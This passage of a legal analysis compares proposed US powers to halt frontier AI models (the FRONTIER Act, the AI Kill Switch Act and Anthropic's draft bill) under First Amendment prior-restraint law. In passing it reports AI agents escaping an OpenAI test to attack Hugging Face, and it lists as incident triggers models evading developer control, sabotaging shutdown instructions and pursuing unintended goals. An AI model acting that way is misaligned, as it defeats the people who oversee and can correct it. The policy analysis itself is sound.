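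Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left little of what Legion wanted a judge to undo. The hydrogen bomb case ended in much the same way, with no ruling from a higher court. Legion's best answer would be *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Commerce has made no public promise about Fable, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it would use the power again.

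Anthropic had good reasons not to sue. Even a quick lawsuit might have outlasted the ban, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". It had also filed confidentially to go public. Still, Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion, and its decision not to sue casts doubt on O'Connor's view in the Dallas case that applicants with much at stake will go to court.

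### An unpublished framework, and what critics would change

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still not public. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. In June, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had described the plan as "voluntary in form".

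Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, since a published test of hacking ability would help hackers. The case for also keeping secret the deadline, the choice of partners and the way to contest a decision seems weaker. *Lakewood* requires limits on an official's power to be explicit, and a developer cannot hold officials to limits it has not read. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that makes one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other.

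Most critics want to regulate such a power rather than abolish it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Members of Congress have already introduced bills in response to the order. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) stresses that nobody outside the talks knows what satisfied the government in June. It also warns that companies may report fewer flaws if they risk losing their models by doing so.

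Some fixes would not require legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control stating the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer could see whether its model was covered. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A published threshold would reduce the government's flexibility somewhat and might encourage developers to stop just short of it. In a future lawsuit, it would also be the government's best evidence that it had not singled out one company.

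## Bills that would let the government halt a model without licensing it

Most critics of the June 2026 order against Anthropic wanted Congress to regulate the power to stop a model. Several proposals would do so without requiring a licence, so a release would be lawful unless an official or a judge stopped it. The proposals differ on who can stop a release, what the government must show, and how long a company must wait before it can challenge the decision.

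### Audits and reports under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925 in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it releases the model, and report any critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit. If its revenue passed $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion, an auditor licensed by Commerce would have to assess the developer continuously.

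The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA does for drugs, but could not stop a release. If the auditor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. If the auditor thought a catastrophic risk was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

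Large developers would also have to file a yearly statement of their ownership and contact details before they could develop or release a frontier model. The bill gives Commerce no power to refuse a statement, so this is not a licence in the usual sense. A developer might still object by citing *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a permit rule for door-to-door canvassers even though the permits were free and the mayor's office issued them routinely. But a filing by a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI is much easier to defend than a rule that applied to neighbours discussing politics on a doorstep.

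The government could use the safety framework to stop a release. A large developer would have to comply with its own framework, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction "ensuring compliance". If the framework ruled out releasing a model with certain abilities, a court could probably block the release without finding that a catastrophe was near. Companies would therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, although Commerce would set minimum requirements.

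According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no harm. One of the three is a model escaping its developer's control. The government would thus learn about small failures but could issue emergency orders only over very large risks. This division suits the First Amendment because reporting an incident does not stop anyone from speaking.

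### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

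The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. The bill does not specify how likely the disaster must be, whereas Justice Stewart asked in the Pentagon Papers case whether harm would "surely" and immediately follow.

The bill also repeats a flaw in the Romney–Reed bill by counting information as already public only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for explaining what a rival's model already explains. The drafting is better in that it lists help with weapons separately from attacks the model carries out itself, so a court that objected to orders about a model's explanations could leave the power over its attacks in place.

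The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order would normally follow notice and a chance for the company to fix the problem, but the Secretary could issue it without notice if the danger left no time. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing within the department. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing "adequate evidence". The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with new findings.

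No court could review whether the evidence justified a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The Secretary could let a provisional order run for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted, and then drop it without a judge ever examining the evidence. The bill does allow claims that the emergency power itself violates the Constitution. It is less clear about whether a company could claim that a particular order violates the First Amendment, though a court would probably read the wording loosely enough to hear that claim.

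Once an order was final, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which courts usually defer to agencies. But an order that violated the First Amendment would be unlawful, so a judge who regarded the release as speech could still apply Stewart's test.

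The procedure is much better than the one Commerce used in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order, and could limit the order to certain users or uses. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill might not have prevented the June order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a different danger, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

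Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November 2026 she published a summary of a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency order.

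### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) reached the House on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would make companies keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so it seems to omit those that only publish weights.

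Under this bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident." Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include sabotaging a shutdown instruction and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, neither of which requires any harm. Read literally, the definition might cover an agent that misunderstood its instructions and booked the wrong flight. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole system over such a mistake.

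The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. These procedures are weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, although a company would reach a judge sooner.

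The bill's main constitutional strength is that its triggers depend on what a system has done, so nobody would have to predict a catastrophe or judge how dangerous an explanation is. But it might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test and used an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to others. The government could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped, but the model would still have been unreleased.

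Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, a drawback for Democrats.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill on catastrophic risks. Newsquawk, a financial news feed, relayed a Punchbowl report that they had been close to an agreement until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The talks have covered a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. A duty of care is usually enforced by lawsuits after harm has occurred, so it would not by itself stop a release.

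Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill on Capitol Hill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, even if it found an imminent danger. No other agency or official could suspend one. The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent danger that a cyberattack, the creation of a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

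The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* observes that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it. Anthropic benefits if models are hard to stop, and its draft would probably have prevented Commerce from cutting off Fable 5 with a letter in June, so there is good reason to read it sceptically. But *Freedman* also required film censors to go to court and prove their case, so the draft's court requirement has a basis independent of Anthropic's interests.

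*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft. Critics object that the draft makes it much harder to block a model than the FRONTIER Act does, and that it lets auditors vouch for their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done.

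The criticism that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are too high also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers. Anthropic has promised to rewrite only its wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The three texts compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
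| What the government must show | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | That a listed incident has already occurred, in some cases without harm | A foreseeable and imminent danger of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act, from three causes |
| When a judge is involved | After a final order, which could take 45 days | After the order, with no deadline for a ruling | Before the model stops |
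| How long a halt lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | Not reported |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | Not reported |

### A judge's order is still a prior restraint

Anthropic's draft has the best procedure of the three because a company would keep its model on the market until the government had persuaded someone independent that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon shows the practical value of that protection. The company had insisted on safeguards that kept its models from being used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk", and on 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that this was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). An official who had to prove a danger to a judge would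 find it harder to use a halt power as a punishment.

A judge's involvement does not solve the First Amendment problem, because court orders that forbid speech are "classic examples of prior restraints", as the Supreme Court wrote in *Alexander v. United States* (1993). Judges issued the orders against Near, the *New York Times* and *The Progressive*. If releasing a model is speech, a judge acting under Anthropic's draft would have to apply something like Stewart's test as well as the statute. That test requires that the harm will "surely" happen, which is much harder to show than the "foreseeable" catastrophe in the draft.

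Judges also have to follow strict procedures when they restrain speech. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), officials in a Maryland town obtained a ten-day order against a white supremacist rally without telling the organisers. The Supreme Court held the order invalid because nobody had tried to notify them. In *National Socialist Party v. Skokie* (1977), the Court held that Illinois had to give Nazi marchers an immediate appeal or suspend the injunction against them. A law that sent every case to a judge could still be unconstitutional if it denied the company a hearing or a quick appeal.

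An injunction can be harder to resist than a licensing law, because under *Walker* a company generally must obey it until a court lifts it.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official issue an emergency order and require a court to enforce it. If a company disobeyed, the judge would have to issue an injunction without considering whether disobedience would cause irreparable harm. Congress can relax the irreparable-harm requirement for ordinary regulation, but it cannot relax a constitutional test. If the order restrained speech, the judge would therefore still have to consider irreparable harm.

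Going to court takes time, which is the critics' best argument against Anthropic's draft. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but only if the government has its evidence ready. If a model were already attacking hospitals, even a few hours would matter. In such a case, Congress could let the Secretary act alone for two or three days, far less than the FRONTIER Act's 45, and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

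### Stopping a model already on sale

The legal test is broadly the same whether the government blocks a model's first release or withdraws it from sale, since *Near* concerned a newspaper that had already published nine issues. *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989) also supports this view. Officials had seized the contents of an adult bookshop before trial, and the Supreme Court held that the government could not take books out of circulation until a court had found them obscene after hearing both sides. The provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would affect a model in a similar way to that seizure.

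However, the government usually has better evidence after a release, when officials can point to what users have done with a model instead of predicting what they will do. If a model on sale has repeatedly broken into computers by itself, the government might avoid the prior-restraint test by arguing that it is stopping conduct, as New York did when it closed the bookshop in *Arcara*.

Withdrawal also does more damage to people who depend on the model. A hospital that has built its records system around it could lose that system overnight. The Kill Switch bill partly addresses this by having Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of returning to an earlier version. A court would probably expect the government to try such measures before a total shutdown.

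Neither kind of order would do much about published weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights, and officials could not find most such people anyway.

### How a halt power differs from a licence

A halt power affects far less speech than a licence, because officials would never have to act on most models. But an order that names one model resembles the injunction in *Near*, so each order has to pass Stewart's test. A licence that applies to every developer may only have to satisfy the more lenient rules for permit schemes.

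A halt power also lets officials choose which model to stop. Under a licensing law, every developer faces the same review, so a company can compare its treatment with a rival's. An official using a halt power may never have examined the rival's model. The FRONTIER Act's written findings help with this problem, and they would help more if the Secretary had to explain why comparable models stayed on sale.

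The most serious weakness of a halt power is that the government may use it too late. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its risk report at the same time as the weights, so the government might learn of a danger only once the weights are public. Auditors could warn Commerce earlier, but only the largest companies would have to employ them. Requiring a short notice period before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights would solve much of this problem. The 45 days of access in Senator Warner's Safety Board bill would give testers enough time to examine the model and government lawyers enough time to go to court if necessary.

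### State disclosure laws and liability

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 together cover risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, without requiring approval of a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three as laws that the July text of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override. These laws do not prevent speech, but they may compel it, which the First Amendment also limits. Under *NIFLA*, the government may require a company to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own services, which should cover reporting the theft of a model's weights. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, because experts disagree about how to measure it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how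 they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The states can reply that a company describing its own tests is not taking sides in a political argument.

Under the prior-restraint doctrine, courts have traditionally preferred liability after harm, and the FRONTIER Act would leave general state law, including ordinary negligence claims, in place. Representative Ro Khanna has called for companies to face liability, according to Semafor. But the First Amendment also limits liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which had conceded for purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. A developer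 that tries to block dangerous answers is much closer to the encyclopedia's publisher. People harmed by its model would have a better claim if they sued over what the model did, or over safeguards the company knew were broken.
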